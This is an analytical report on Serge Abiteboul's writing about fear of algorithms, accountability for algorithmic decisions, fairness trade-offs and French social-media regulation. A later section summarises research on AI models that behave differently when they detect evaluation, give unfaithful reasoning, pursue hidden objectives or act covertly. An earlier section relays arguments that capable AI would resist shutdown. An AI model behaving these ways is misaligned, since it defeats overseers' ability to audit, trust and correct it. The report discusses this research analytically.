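# Serge Abiteboul on AI regulation, responsibility and public fears of AI

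## Abiteboul's background and early writing on fear of algorithms, to 2020

Serge Abiteboul (born 1953) is a French computer scientist known for his work in database theory, the study of how to organise and query large collections of data. Since the mid-2010s he has also written for general readers about digital society, including the fear of algorithms, who should answer for decisions that software makes or recommends, and what the state should do about these issues. Abiteboul and Dowek (2017) gave the fullest early account of the fear in *Le temps des algorithmes*, a short book published in English in 2020 as *The Age of Algorithms*. Gilles Dowek, like Abiteboul, worked at Inria, the French national institute for research in computing.

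### Researcher, adviser, regulator

Abiteboul joined Inria in 1982, after doctoral work in California, intending to stay a year or two. He was still there at the start of 2014, when Schafer (2014) interviewed him about his career in *Au cœur des données*. In the interview, he recalled belonging to the same research group at Stanford as Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who went on to build one of the most influential algorithms in the world. When they presented their plan for a web search engine, Abiteboul and the rest of the group were sceptical because the index would have to be so large. Some months later, Page and Brin gave him a first demonstration. He searched for "Rodin" on their system, Google, and on Infoseek, then one of the most popular search engines, and Google won easily.

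His interest in social questions came later. He told Schafer that it began with a year of teaching at the Collège de France in 2011–12. In 2013 he joined the Conseil national du numérique, a body that advises the French government on digital policy. In its working group on digital inclusion, he met people whom the move to online services had shut out, a problem that had been abstract to him until then. Institut Montaigne's profile *Serge Abiteboul* also gives 2013 as the year he joined but has no end date; he was still a member when Schafer's interview appeared in print in October 2014. He also co-founded Binaire, a blog about computing hosted by the newspaper *Le Monde*. Binaire was publishing by October 2014.

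On 12 January 2018, the president of the National Assembly, François de Rugy, appointed Abiteboul to the board of Arcep, which regulates electronic communications, the post and press distribution in France. He took up the seat on 15 January. According to Arcep's *The President of the National Assembly appoints Serge Abiteboul* (2018), the board has seven members, who each serve a single six-year term that nobody can cut short. Abiteboul served his full term, and Arcep named Xavier Merlin as his replacement from 12 January 2024.

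The French book came out a year before Abiteboul became a regulator, and the English one two years after. The copyright page of *The Age of Algorithms* wrongly dates the French original to 2020, which makes the argument look three years more recent than it is.

Abiteboul and Dowek share the credit for the chapters, and there is no sure way to divide the ideas between them. At a French Academy of Sciences debate on digital ethics in May 2017, Dowek spoke on algorithms and Abiteboul on data (Académie des sciences, 2017), but this is only a slight hint of how they divided the work.

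### What an algorithm is

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. *The Age of Algorithms* opens by comparing algorithms to recipes, and Cambridge University Press (2020) reprints a line in which the reviewer Simona Chiodo praises the comparison for its clarity. The book then names the parts that most algorithms share, which Haack (2021) lists in a review as assignment, sequencing, loop and test. For example, to find the largest number in a list, a person writes down the first number (assignment) and goes to the next one (sequencing). If that number is larger than the one written down, it replaces it (test). The last two steps repeat until the list runs out (loop).

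Nobody is afraid of algorithms in the narrow sense, but in their public writing Abiteboul and Dowek use the word much more broadly. They apply it to telephone operating systems and search engines that thousands of people have worked on, and to AI systems.

Many AI systems are built with machine learning, which the theorist Luciana Parisi calls "the inverse of programming" in a passage quoted in *The Incalculability of the Generated Text*. To filter junk mail the older way, a programmer writes rules, such as blocking a certain sender or flagging a certain phrase. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose program until it sorts them the same way. No one writes the final rule, and often no one can work it out from the numbers afterwards. This matters because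 the book's case against fear rests on the fact that people make algorithms.

### Fear and ignorance

In 2014, before the book, Schafer asked Abiteboul whether people should fear the coming flood of data. Abiteboul attributed the worry to people's loss of control over their own data, which was scattered over ten or a hundred systems in the cloud, rather than to ignorance. He wondered how to stop the American government from learning everything about him through its surveillance programme, Prism. He wanted laws, better practices, new technical tools and users with real digital literacy. Later in the interview, he argued that everyone, including plumbers and farmers, should learn computing to avoid becoming slaves to software that others had developed.

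On 23 January 2017, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, president of the French data-protection authority (CNIL), opened a series of public debates on the ethics of algorithms. She said that algorithms hold promise but frighten the French, according to CNIL's *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017). *Le temps des algorithmes*, published the same month, offered a diagnosis of this fear.

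Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) give the shortest version of their diagnosis in *Living in the Algorithmic Age*, a post on their publisher's blog dated 19 March 2020, which asks why people blame algorithms for their troubles. They accept that algorithms push people out of their comfort zone, but focus on another cause, that people agree to use algorithms without knowing what they are or how they work. "Our dreams and our fears are the consequences of this ignorance," they write, applying the explanation to enthusiasm as well as fear. They argue that someone who does not know how a thing works can imagine it as a mysterious being with supernatural powers and perhaps evil intentions.

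The authors counter this picture by pointing out that algorithms have no intentions of their own. Human beings designed them, and "They are what we want them to be." If fear comes from ignorance, explaining the basics to the general public should let people separate well-founded fears from unfounded ones and then decide what they want algorithms to do. In the book's chapter on education, Haack notes, the authors distinguish the general knowledge of algorithms that everybody needs from the first course for future computer scientists.

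Pitte (2017), presenting an interview with the two authors for the online radio station Canal Académie, quoted almost the same lines from the French edition, except that there algorithms *will be* what we want them to be. The future tense is better because it makes the sentence an appeal to citizens to take charge, which is hard to dispute. In the present tense it is a doubtful description, since it suggests that the search engines and recommendation feeds of 2020 already were what "we" wanted. The people who designed them, the companies that paid for them and the people who used them did not all want the same thing. Abiteboul made this point more sharply in his remark about becoming a slave to other people's software.

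In the post, the authors link ignorance to fear but offer no evidence. The CNIL event provided a little, as younger and better-off respondents were less worried than others. That fits the authors' diagnosis if those groups know more about computing. But another explanation fits equally well: people with money and prospects have less reason to worry about software that screens loan or job applications. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require comparing people of similar means who differ in what they know about computing.

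A harder problem is that some of the people who feared AI were experts. April's *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?* transcribes a debate at the Sorbonne in March 2018. The host, Nicolas Martin, began with Stephen Hawking's warning that machines could overtake humans, and named Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mustafa Suleyman as sharing it. Hawking was a physicist, but Gates built a software company and Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, so ignorance of what an algorithm is cannot explain their worry. Experts can still forecast badly, as the Stanford group's doubts about Google show, but their expertise means that at least some of the fear needs an answer on its merits.

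Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) accept that some fears of algorithms are justified. They promise to separate "justified fears from unfounded anxieties", and several of their own forecasts are worrying. In the chapter on employment, they conclude that the model of the salaried employee "is on its way out" and that societies will have to invent alternatives to both wage work and precariousness. They also point out how easily someone could alter a payroll program to pay a bonus by nationality or skin colour. In *Algorithmes et Concurrence*, slides for a talk in April 2017, Abiteboul (2017) listed surveillance and intrusive marketing among the risks. These worries all involve a person or company behind the algorithm, whereas the fears that Abiteboul and Dowek treat as magical thinking make the algorithm itself the adversary.

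The jacket text of *The Age of Algorithms* describes public attitudes to algorithms as swinging between extremes, including "fear that they will enslave us", which Abiteboul and Dowek want to get beyond. Nagaraj (2021), in *Review of The Age of Algorithms by Serge Abiteboul and Gilles Dowek*, mistakenly attributed this fear to Abiteboul and Dowek themselves, writing that they dread that algorithms may subjugate humans.

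### Machines more intelligent than people

Near the end of the book, in *Can an Algorithm Be Intelligent?*, Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) describe a new fear that other beings will one day overtake or even enslave humanity. These beings might be transhumans (enhanced people whom natural selection would favour) or computers more intelligent than their makers. Abiteboul and Dowek then turn the fear into a question that computer scientists have asked since the 1950s, whether an algorithm can be intelligent. They divide that question into two more, what "intelligent" means and whether people can create an intelligent being.

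Their answer, which continues in the next chapter, *Can an Algorithm Have Feelings?* (2020), is to divide intelligence into separate faculties. People used to think intelligence made them unique. Humans and machines then have to be compared one faculty at a time, and the results are mixed. Machines play better chess and humans speak better Japanese, though they add that machines may one day be better at Japanese too. The difference between humans and machines then seems more one "of degree than of nature", and the border between them blurs, which also makes the idea of an augmented human thinkable. According to Haack, these closing chapters also cover creativity, emotions and consciousness.

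This account of intelligence has held up well. The Japanese example is dated, since chatbots now converse fluently in the language, but the authors had allowed for that. The account is much weaker as a reply to the fear, and I would say it supports the fear instead.

 

If humans differed from machines in nature, they could count on a permanent advantage, but a difference of degree can shrink, and machines already play chess better than humans.

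The objection available at the time did not depend on the definition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. He argued that such skill can serve almost any final goal, so a highly capable system need not share human aims. Almost any goal is also easier to reach for a system that has more resources and that nobody switches off, so such a system would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever its makers intended.

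Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people will give a machine a goal that leaves out something they care about, and that a machine good at pursuing the goal will sacrifice whatever was left out. One of his examples is software that picks items for a social media feed to maximise clicks. The software can show people what they like, but it can also shift their tastes until their clicks become easier to predict, even if no one wants that outcome.

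French readers could have encountered these ideas early. Bostrom's book had been out for more than two years when *Le temps des algorithmes* appeared, and in a French survey of AI, Fondation Télécom (2016) mentioned an initiative that Russell had launched in January 2015. *Human Compatible* came out between the French and English editions of *Le temps des algorithmes*.

The authors' main point, that algorithms have no intentions, does not answer this objection. Bostrom and Russell assume only that a machine has an objective and the ability to pursue it, not that it has malice, consciousness or feelings. Splitting intelligence into faculties could have helped, because it raises the question of which ones a machine would need to escape human control. The authors do not take up that question in their summaries of these chapters. Long-range planning and persuasion would matter much more than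 chess.

The two sides do disagree about the claim that algorithms will be what people want them to be. Bostrom and Russell hold that designers must also be able to state what they want and check that the system does it. Machine learning makes both harder, since no one writes the final rule. Even for ordinary programs, checking is limited in principle. Haack lists undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case, among the topics of the book's fifth chapter. One such problem is whether an arbitrary program will behave as its author intended. Engineers can still verify particular programs, often very well, but making a program does not by itself give anyone control over it.

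The book contains the start of a better reply to Bostrom and Russell, though in another context. Asked whether algorithms should replace judges in sentencing, Abiteboul and Dowek answer "not yet". People can refuse to hand over a power, and Bostrom and Russell themselves hold that the danger depends on what a system can do as well as on its aims. Refusing works only while people can tell which powers are safe to give, and while companies and states hold back even when a rival does not. In *Time to Choose*, Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) grant that the same inventions make possible both the better world people hope for and the nightmare they fear. In the book's last lines, which Haack quotes, they admit that avoiding "the pitfalls of selfishness and fear" will not be easy. Selfishness is the more serious of the two for the objection that Bostrom and Russell raise.

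## Who answers for an algorithm's decision: the position of 2017 to 2021

If algorithms have no intentions and people design them, then a person must answer for the harm an algorithm does. In *The Responsibility of Algorithms*, a chapter of their book, Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) treat the algorithm as a tool that people can use well or badly. They call discrimination wrong "whether it is carried out by a human or an algorithm". Their example of a rigged payroll program is an easy case because the culprit acted on purpose. According to Haack, the chapter also discusses liability for self-driving cars, where an accident may happen although nobody meant any harm.

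Abiteboul worked on the harder cases in talks from 2017 onwards. He gave his fullest answer in *Qualité, équité, transparence, vérification et explicabilité des décisions algorithmiques* (2021), an article he wrote alone for the journal *Annales des Mines* while on the board of Arcep. It set out what people should require of software that makes decisions about them.

### Authority, responsibility and trust

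The article begins with the kind of authority that software has acquired over people by influencing decisions in health care, justice and banking and by choosing much of what they read. Authority ought to bring responsibility, and users will trust or distrust algorithms depending on whether it does. Abiteboul calls this the triangle of authority, responsibility and trust. He had already shown it in a January 2020 talk, *Responsible Data Management* (Abiteboul, 2020), where he tied authority to legitimacy and quoted Spider-Man's uncle on great power and great responsibility. His main example both times was the social network, which bans users under rules that no electorate approved.

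In the French text, Abiteboul writes of algorithms "assuming" their responsibility. The quotation marks are his, and they are needed because a program cannot be sued. He does not say how to divide responsibility among the people who design, sell and use the program. *Responsible Data Management* (2022), a later article by Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues with the same title as the talk, states more firmly that accountability "always rests with a person". That person may be a decision-maker, a regulator, a business leader or a software developer, but the article leaves open which of them it is.

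### Quality

Abiteboul accepts that software will contain errors. Even a professionally proofread novel has spelling mistakes, so nobody should expect Windows XP, with its 40 million lines of code, to be perfect. Software can also go wrong when the code does exactly what its programmers intended, because the data are incomplete or biased, people misuse the software, or nobody analysed the problem well enough.

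Abiteboul uses the self-driving car to illustrate how strict the standard for algorithms should be. Some people would ban such cars from the road if there were any risk of a fatal accident. He thinks this disproportionate when everyone already shares the road with drunk drivers and drivers who see badly. But he thinks it legitimate to demand a lower risk than with human drivers, because software is simpler to analyse and "correct" than people. The English translation, Abiteboul (2021), in *The quality, fairness, transparency and accountability of algorithmic decisions*, replaces this comparison with a requirement that the risk be "statistically very low". A car that killed half as many people as human drivers do would meet the standard in the French original but might not meet this one.

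The French standard can be tested, but testing it on deaths takes a long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles it would take. There were then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering *n* hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−1.09*n*), which drops to 5% at about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without killing anyone before its makers could claim, with 95% confidence, to match human drivers. Injuries are more common, so they can be compared sooner. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than they estimated for human drivers. This is the right kind of evidence for Abiteboul's standard, though it comes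 from the company that operates the cars.

Machine learning complicates the question of quality because the result depends on the data as well as the code. Abiteboul's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Issues in Ethical Data Management* (Abiteboul, 2018), slides for a talk in Grenoble, gives its accuracy as 61%. In the 2021 article he calls its results very poor and cites a report in *The Atlantic* that it predicted crime no better than random people. COMPAS therefore fails the test he sets for cars, of doing better than humans. The article does not compare COMPAS with a court's own judges, which would be more useful to the court.

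### Fairness without intent

In slides from April 2017, Abiteboul was fairly optimistic that algorithms could be fair. He wrote that humans are unfair and inconsistent, and that American judges sentence Black defendants more heavily. He argued that an algorithm is fair and consistent, and unaffected by race, gender or the time of day, if its makers design it that way. He added that an algorithm can also be unfair.

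The staplers came from the website of Staples, an American office-supply chain. Its software linked the price to the customer's distance from a shop that sold staplers. Such shops are rare in poor districts, so people there paid more. Abiteboul writes that the company did not know this. Such a pricing rule needs no information about income, so it is insensitive to income in the sense of the 2017 slide, but it still charges poorer customers more. Leaving a characteristic out of a program is therefore not enough to make it fair. If responsibility required intent, nobody would answer for these prices. It seems better to hold the company responsible for what it could have found out, since it set the rule and could have compared prices across districts.

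Unfairness can also enter before the deciding program runs. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*, describe a database query that supplies a selection program with 900 men and 100 women, although women are half the population. If the program must pick 50 women and 50 men, each woman has a one in two chance of being selected and each man has a one in eighteen chance. A looser query that returned 1,000 men and 500 women would narrow the gap, giving each woman a one in ten chance and each man a one in twenty chance.

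Stoyanovich and colleagues give a subtler case, in which Ann is a data scientist at a job-search company. Older applicants often leave "years of experience" blank for fear of age discrimination. Ann's software fills each blank with the most common value, which makes these applicants look less experienced, so the system matches them with lower-paid jobs. Filling blanks this way is a standard technique, and Ann had no reason to think about age when she chose it.

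Abiteboul adds a duty towards the individual user, which he calls loyalty: software should work the way its provider says it does. A restaurant site that says its ratings are based only on customers' reviews must not favour restaurants that buy its services.

### Why two definitions of fairness conflict

COMPAS raises a problem that careful design cannot remove. The 2018 slides summarise an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend, while white defendants were more likely to get a lower-risk label and then reoffend. But the score was fair by another definition. In the article, Abiteboul cites a lecture by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg for the result that COMPAS could not satisfy both definitions at once, though each looks convincing.

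One definition requires that the same share of flagged people go on to reoffend in every group. The other requires that people who will not reoffend be equally likely to be flagged by mistake, whatever their group. An example invented for this report shows the conflict. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
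|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 300 | 180 |
| All people the score flags | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag means the same in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. The general relation is short. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *s* the share of reoffenders that the score finds, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then

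false alarm rate = *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

When *s* and *v* are equal across groups, the false alarm rate still depends on *p*. The groups can then have equal false alarm rates only if they reoffend at the same rate, or if the score raises no false alarms or flags no reoffenders. To lower group A's false alarm rate to 17% without changing what a flag means, the score would have to flag only about 26% of group A's reoffenders.

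Abiteboul and Stoyanovich are not surprised by such results. They call fairness subjective, dependent on context and highly politicised, and want software that lets people choose among definitions and see the trade-offs of each. The 2017 slide therefore needs to be qualified. An algorithm can be fair by design, but only under a definition that somebody has chosen, and whoever chose it should answer for that choice.

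The 2021 article does not fully account for this. Its section on fairness states that COMPAS disadvantaged ethnic minorities by reproducing the biases of certain American judges. ProPublica's figures measure errors in predicting reoffending, but they do not show that judges' biases caused those errors. As the table shows, unequal reoffending rates alone can produce unequal false alarms. The recorded rates may also be skewed, for instance if police arrest members of one group more readily. Stoyanovich and colleagues compare data to a mirror whose reflection alone cannot show whether it distorts a fair world or accurately reflects an unfair one.

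### Transparency and verification

Abiteboul values transparency because it forces companies and states to show their choices, and perhaps their mistakes. His example is the allocation of university places in France, which officials long handled out of public view. Then software took over, first APB and later Parcoursup, and in his view this made the allocation fairer. Once the code was open, anyone could study the rules and object to them.

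The open code left out an important part of the process, though. Parcoursup's national program works from rankings of applicants that the universities supply, so an applicant could not learn from the code why a course had ranked her low. A 2018 law let universities keep their ranking methods confidential, and they did not have to publish their criteria until April 2020, when France's Constitutional Council required them to do so after each admissions round. The case supports Abiteboul and Stoyanovich's 2019 point that publishing code is rarely enough without openness about the data.

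Abiteboul argues that transparency makes verification easier but cannot replace it. The encryption software in Debian, a free operating system, contained a flaw that weakened users' security keys. Anyone could read the code, but two years passed before someone examined it and found the bug.

He describes two ways to verify an algorithm. An auditor can analyse the code and the data that guide it, which resembles proving a theorem. Or the auditor can observe the algorithm's effects, which is more like studying the climate or the human heart.

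A proof can cover every case, even untested ones. But the auditor needs access to the code and data, which requires a cumbersome audit if the owner keeps them closed. The auditor also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers can write one for a driverless metro that must not break down, but for fairness they first have to choose between definitions, as COMPAS shows. Abiteboul notes that researchers had done little work on proofs of fairness.

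Researchers can study a closed system by observing its behaviour. AdFisher, a tool by Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta, created simulated job seekers who were identical except for gender and recorded the adverts that Google showed them. According to Abiteboul's 2018 slides, Google showed adverts for a coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times. A second experiment, in July 2014, found a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. The 2021 article reports the bias but not the second experiment.

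AdFisher's makers could not tell who had caused the difference. It might have been Google, the advertiser, or rival advertisers who paid more to reach women. Observation can thus establish a harm without showing who should answer for it. Another of Abiteboul's slides illustrates that totals can also mislead. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Such a gap can look like discrimination in the totals but disappear or reverse when an auditor compares applicants within each department.

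### Explanations and the right to contest

A person can know how an algorithm works in general without knowing why it made a particular decision about her. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich imagine someone who enters her details into a scoring system and gets back the number 42. She does not learn why she got that score, how she compares with others or how she could do better.

In the 2021 article, Abiteboul writes that if a diagnostic program answers "appendicitis", the doctor also needs the reasoning and statistics behind the answer to accept the diagnosis, inform the patient, order more tests or consult a colleague. He admits that machine learning often cannot provide these. He writes that it is still used in medicine to detect tumours, but that systems with explicit rules are preferred for general diagnosis because they can show their reasoning.

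In 2016, French and European law began to require explanations of algorithmic decisions, through the Digital Republic Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. Abiteboul thinks the law can require more of algorithms than of people. Citizens accept few explanations from human decision-makers and often cannot check them, whereas it is technically possible to demand far more from algorithms. He also thinks people should be able to appeal against an algorithm's decision, as they can against a judge's, because the algorithm can be wrong. Such appeals depend on explanations, since someone who does not know the reasons for a decision has little basis for contesting it.

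### Is software easier to analyse and correct than people?

The stricter standard for cars and the stronger duty to explain both depend on Abiteboul's claim that software is simpler to analyse and correct than people. The claim is sound for programs with written rules. A programmer can find and change the rule behind the stapler prices, but no one can do the same with a sales manager's prejudice. The claim is harder to defend for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote.

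Experiments on a model are easier than experiments on a person. An auditor can submit the same loan application ten thousand times and change only the applicant's gender, but a judge cannot hear the same case twice with a fresh mind. However, Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. An audit that relies on observing a model is less informative if the model behaves better during the audit than afterwards. People also behave better when watched, so this narrows the advantage of testing software over testing people but does not reverse it.

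Explanations are a bigger problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A doctor using such a system would get the justification Abiteboul asks for but could not rely on it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also give confident but wrong accounts of their own choices.

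Researchers can look inside a model, though. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model for its method, it described carrying the one, as schools teach it. Nobody could expose a mistaken human explanation so directly. But the technique gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

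What an auditor can find also depends on access, as Abiteboul said of proofs. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, failed. A hospital or a court that rents a model over the internet usually has only the fourth team's access, so for such a customer the claim that algorithms can explain themselves better than people is doubtful.

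Correction has become less predictable too. Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, trained the o3 model not to act covertly, and reported in 2025 that covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. No training course for human staff is likely to match that, and the improvement carries over to every copy of the model. But o3 also became better at recognising tests, which accounted for part of the gain. Retraining can also change behaviour far from its target. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Changing one rule in the stapler software would have had no such effect. Abiteboul's comparison still favours software over people, but for these models it no longer justifies much confidence that a fault, once found, will be easy to remove cleanly.

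### A collective choice

Abiteboul argues that even software that met all these requirements would not settle whether people should hand decisions to it. He writes that no degree of transparency or perfection could by itself end their reluctance, because they also want to keep some decisions for themselves. Some people see the self-driving car as a loss of freedom or feel that it treats them like children, while for someone too old to drive safely it means independence. Robots working as care assistants, judges or police officers raise the question more sharply, and Abiteboul expects the answers to change as people get used to more sophisticated software.

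This goes further than the book did. There, Abiteboul and Dowek answered "not yet" to algorithms that pass sentence, which left room for them once the software was good enough. By 2021, Abiteboul no longer considers good software sufficient. He insists that people must not hand decisions to algorithms out of convenience or laziness, and that any transfer must result from a collective choice.

He does not say how they would make it, except that citizens alone cannot impose ethical behaviour on very powerful companies and the state must help through law. Recruitment shows how hard this is. Stoyanovich and colleagues report that employers buy automated hiring systems to screen candidates faster and with less paperwork, in a market worth $580 million in 2019, and that candidates rarely have a say in whether a machine screens them. Software took over the first reading of job applications because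 many employers each bought it for convenience, without a decision by parliament or a public vote. If society later decides against the practice, employers may no longer have the staff who used to read the applications.

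## How the state should regulate platforms: proposals of 2017 to 2022

Most of Abiteboul's proposals for state regulation concern social networks and date from before generative AI. Social networks spread much as automated hiring did, through many separate choices made for convenience. By the late 2010s, a few companies were deciding what billions of people could post and what they saw first. Abiteboul came to the subject of regulation through the issue of competition.

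### Changing the business model

In slides for a talk on algorithms and competition at the French Treasury on 25 April 2017, Abiteboul warned that a few companies were concentrating the world's data and much of its computing power. A network becomes more useful as more people join it, so the largest one tends to attract new users. These companies could offer better services than their rivals, and could also destroy those rivals. But he admired the services, which anyone could use whatever their income.

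He asked his audience, as homework, how Google differs from Wikipedia. Google is funded by advertising, seeks profit and does not disclose its biases, while Wikipedia is funded by contributions and seeks the truth, and its editors correct each other's biases. If both had to be neutral, he suggested, people could see them as two public services with different sources of income. A neutral platform does not favour its own services. He pointed out that nobody asks the newspaper *Le Monde* or the supermarket chain Carrefour to be neutral, and asked why. One answer is that a shopper can easily go to another supermarket, while someone who leaves a dominant network also leaves her contacts behind.

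In his slides, Abiteboul attributes competition problems to business models, which people can change. As an alternative, he proposed the personal information management system, which would also remedy the scattering of data that had worried him in 2014. A person would keep all her information on her own machine and choose the software. Outside services could connect to the system, or she could store copies there of the data they hold. A company could then no longer retain her as a customer just by holding her data.

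A user can move her photographs to another service but not her contacts. There was also little demand for control over data. In L'Humanité Magazine (2023), Abiteboul observed that the largest platforms now let users download their data, but that few users do so and the file is hard to use.

In 2017, Abiteboul listed law and regulation as one of four tools, alongside better software, users' associations and education. By 2021 he was relying more on the state, because he doubted that citizens alone could make powerful companies behave ethically. He pointed to the work of the "Facebook mission" as an example of the laws he had in mind.

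### Inside Facebook

The mission grew out of an agreement between President Emmanuel Macron and Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in November 2018, to let a French team study how Facebook moderated hate speech. The team's seven experts, including Abiteboul, and three rapporteurs came from several ministries, Arcep and the broadcasting regulator. Their conclusions appeared in May 2019 as the French government's *Créer un cadre français de responsabilisation des réseaux sociaux* (2019). The text is collective, so individual proposals can't be attributed to Abiteboul, but he defended it in November 2019 at SNV, a Berlin think tank, whose *Transcript for the Background Discussion "How social media could be regulated"* (2019) records his remarks.

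In January and February 2019, the team spent several working days with Facebook in Paris, Dublin and Barcelona. They found that the company was making a serious effort. It had published detailed rules, hired more staff and built algorithms to detect forbidden posts, and it was considering an independent board to review its decisions. The team also saw that platforms had alternatives to deleting a post, such as hiding it behind a warning or no longer listing it.

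Nobody outside Facebook could tell how well this worked. Each user sees a personalised selection, so a researcher who opens an account sees only a tiny fraction of the content. Outsiders can find a hateful post that Facebook missed, but a few missed posts among billions do not show that the system is failing. The company also wrote the rules, changed them without any public procedure, interpreted them and reported on its own performance.

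The team had this problem too. They admit in the English version, the French government's *Creating a French framework to make social media platforms more accountable* (2019), that they "did not have access to particularly detailed, let alone truly confidential information". Abiteboul was more positive in Berlin, saying they got most of what they wanted, but he added that Facebook never gave them an estimate of how accurate its algorithms and its users' reports were. The team met very happy moderators in Barcelona, then read a press report about moderators in Phoenix and wondered which picture was true.

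The team argued that these gaps did not matter because their task was to design rules for platforms, not to assess Facebook. That is reasonable, but it leaves the report with little evidence of how often moderation failed. Its only figure for the amount of harmful material comes from Facebook, which reported that 23 to 27 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2018 were of content showing graphic violence.

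### Who would be covered, and by what duties

The strictest rules would apply automatically to any network whose monthly users exceeded a set share of a country's population, between 10% and 20%. In France that meant roughly 7 to 13 million people. The regulator would presume that medium-sized networks were behaving well, but could impose the same rules on one that persistently failed to do so. The smallest networks would face only ordinary law and the regulator's advice. The report is unclear about where the medium-sized category begins. It gives a range of 0% to 5% of the population, which probably means that legislators would pick a figure within it.

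Abiteboul was proud of the middle group, which he designed with networks like the Russian site vk.com in mind. He told the Berlin audience that French fascists had moved there after running into trouble on the big platforms, and that the site ignored emails from French cybercrime officers. Among the smallest platforms, he knew of one run by four hobbyists, who published videos from their members. They had to stop accepting videos when the EU's data-protection law arrived because they could not check every one. One listener objected that size was a poor guide to harm, because in a test with fake accounts Instagram had done much worse than Facebook, which had the same owner. Abiteboul replied that he would regulate everybody if he had infinite resources.

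The large networks would have three duties:

- **Ranking:** explain how they order, promote and target posts.
- **Moderation:** explain how they write and enforce their rules, tell people about decisions that affect them, and offer an independent review. They would also publish error rates and figures on how many people saw forbidden posts before removal.
- **Care:** devote enough resources to protecting users from abuse by other members and from manipulation by outsiders.

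The duty to explain ranking reflects the team's view that choosing what people see first is editing in practice, though they did not want to make networks legally liable as publishers. In Berlin, Abiteboul said more bluntly that when you decide to push something to a million people, "for me, you're an editor."

To check what a platform reports about itself, the regulator could open accounts under assumed identities and demand direct access to algorithms. The company could not refuse on grounds of trade secrecy or data protection. If it ignored a public warning, the regulator could make it display a notice to its users and advertisers, or fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The team did not study the 4% figure, which it borrowed from data-protection law. In Berlin, Abiteboul said that the regulator should also be able to block a platform, which the French government report does not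 propose.

Zuckerberg called the proposal a good thing while visiting Paris on 10 May 2019, according to Inquirer Technology's *New French rules for Facebook?* (2019). His approval is weak evidence that the rules were good for the public. A company of Facebook's size can afford a large compliance department, and the team admitted they had not studied how their scheme would affect Facebook's competitors.

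### Why supervise systems instead of posts

The team took their model from banking. A bank supervisor punishes a bank for failing to carry out the required checks, even if no criminal took advantage, but not merely because criminals moved money through it. Similarly, the regulator would examine a network's moderation system and leave the courts to decide whether a given post was illegal.

One reason was free speech. If the state punishes a network for every illegal post it misses, the network will delete doubtful ones to protect itself. Legality is also often hard to judge. The team was shown a post that Abiteboul thought Facebook's rules forbade, and he asked the two lawyers present whether it was illegal in France. One said it clearly was, the other thought it defensible, and after ten minutes they agreed that a judge would have to decide.

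Abiteboul also saw little point in fixed deadlines for removing posts. If 100,000 people see a post in its first hour, removing it just before a 24-hour limit does little good. In 2020, the French parliament passed the Avia law, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts that users had reported. The Constitutional Council struck down this duty that June, partly because it would push platforms to delete lawful posts too. The ruling supports the team's main argument against punishing single mistakes.

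A regulator supervising a system still needs a standard for good performance. Abiteboul wanted the regulator and each platform to agree on statistical targets and revise them regularly, since platforms change quickly. Facebook, for example, changed its privacy policy three times while one of his doctoral students was studying it. Setting the targets involves a choice of values, because catching more hate speech with a given algorithm usually means deleting more lawful posts by mistake, and someone has to decide how many mistakes to accept.

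### Who should decide

Abiteboul did not want unelected companies to make this choice alone, even if they moderated perfectly. During the mission, Facebook added migrants to the groups that its hate-speech rules protect. He agreed with the decision but doubted that the company should be the one to make it. By 2021 Facebook had set up its independent board, which he compared to a supreme court, and he thought it made the network look a little more like a state.

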